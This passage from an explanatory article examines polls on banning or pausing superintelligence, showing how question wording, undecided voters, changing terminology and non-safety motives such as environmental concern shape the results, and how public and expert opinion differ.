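| Data for Progress | For or against the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% for, 25% against |
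| CBS News | How fast AI should develop | More wanted to slow it than to stop it |
| Politico | Pause or continue | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |

Voters seem keen on a ban in the third row and cool towards one in the second, but the different questions could explain this even if nobody changed their mind between June and September. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 25 want no new restrictions, 25 want a ban, and 50 want companies to continue under strict safety rules but would prefer a ban to no new restrictions. If a pollster asks only whether they support a ban, 75 will say yes. If the pollster asks them to choose between a ban and strict safety rules, 75 will choose the rules, because the voters who want no new restrictions also prefer rules to a ban.

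Something similar may explain the real polls. Voters asked about the Sanders and Casar bill could either support it or leave things as they were, so supporting it was the best option for those who wanted strict testing but no ban. The bill also combines a ban, a pause and a new regulator, so the 68% doesn't show how many would vote for the ban alone. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the 64% includes both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who would never allow superhuman AI. The permanent ban in the American bill matches the second view, but the 2025 statement is closer to the first.

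Undecided voters matter as well. In Politico's poll 21% chose neither side, so less than half of everyone asked wanted a pause. Among those who did choose, the share was

48 / (48 + 31) ≈ 61%.

A supporter of the pause could quote the 61% and an opponent could say that a majority had not backed it, and both would be right. Sampling error is small by comparison, since a random sample of 1,007 has a margin of error of about three points.

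The sponsors don't describe their bill consistently either. Sanders told the Associated Press that it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down", but said in his press release that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Voters who prefer slowing to stopping, as they did in the CBS News poll, might support the bill after hearing the first remark but oppose it after the second.

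The word "superintelligence" has also become less reliable in polls. In the same speech to the United Nations, Trump said that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A voter who has picked up that usage may think a ban on superintelligence would ban ChatGPT. Pollsters would need to define the term in every question, and the answers would depend on the definition, just as researchers' answers to AI Impacts depended on whether it asked about tasks or occupations.

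### Whether the public has given its consent

Under the second condition in the 2025 statement, the prohibition stays in place unless there is strong public support for building superintelligence, so it doesn't need a majority in favor of a ban. The condition is clearly unmet in the United States if 64% of adults want superhuman AI not to be developed until it is proven safe, or not at all. But the preference for safe deployment in the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many voters would drop their opposition if they believed the danger had gone. The two conditions may therefore be less independent than they seem. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, public support might follow, except among people who object to it at any level of risk.

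Voters can also favour restrictions for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Some of them might support a pause because it would stop a data centre near their town. Their votes would help pass a law against superintelligence, but wouldn't be evidence that it is dangerous.

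Polls of voters also cannot stand in for polls of experts. The experts in the Pew Research Center's survey were far more hopeful about AI than the public was, so a poll of the public would probably overstate expert support for a ban. Voters have as much right as researchers to decide what risks their country should run and whether they want superintelligence at all. But most voters have no special knowledge of whether alignment will work or whether inspectors could find hidden chips, and polling more of them would not change that.
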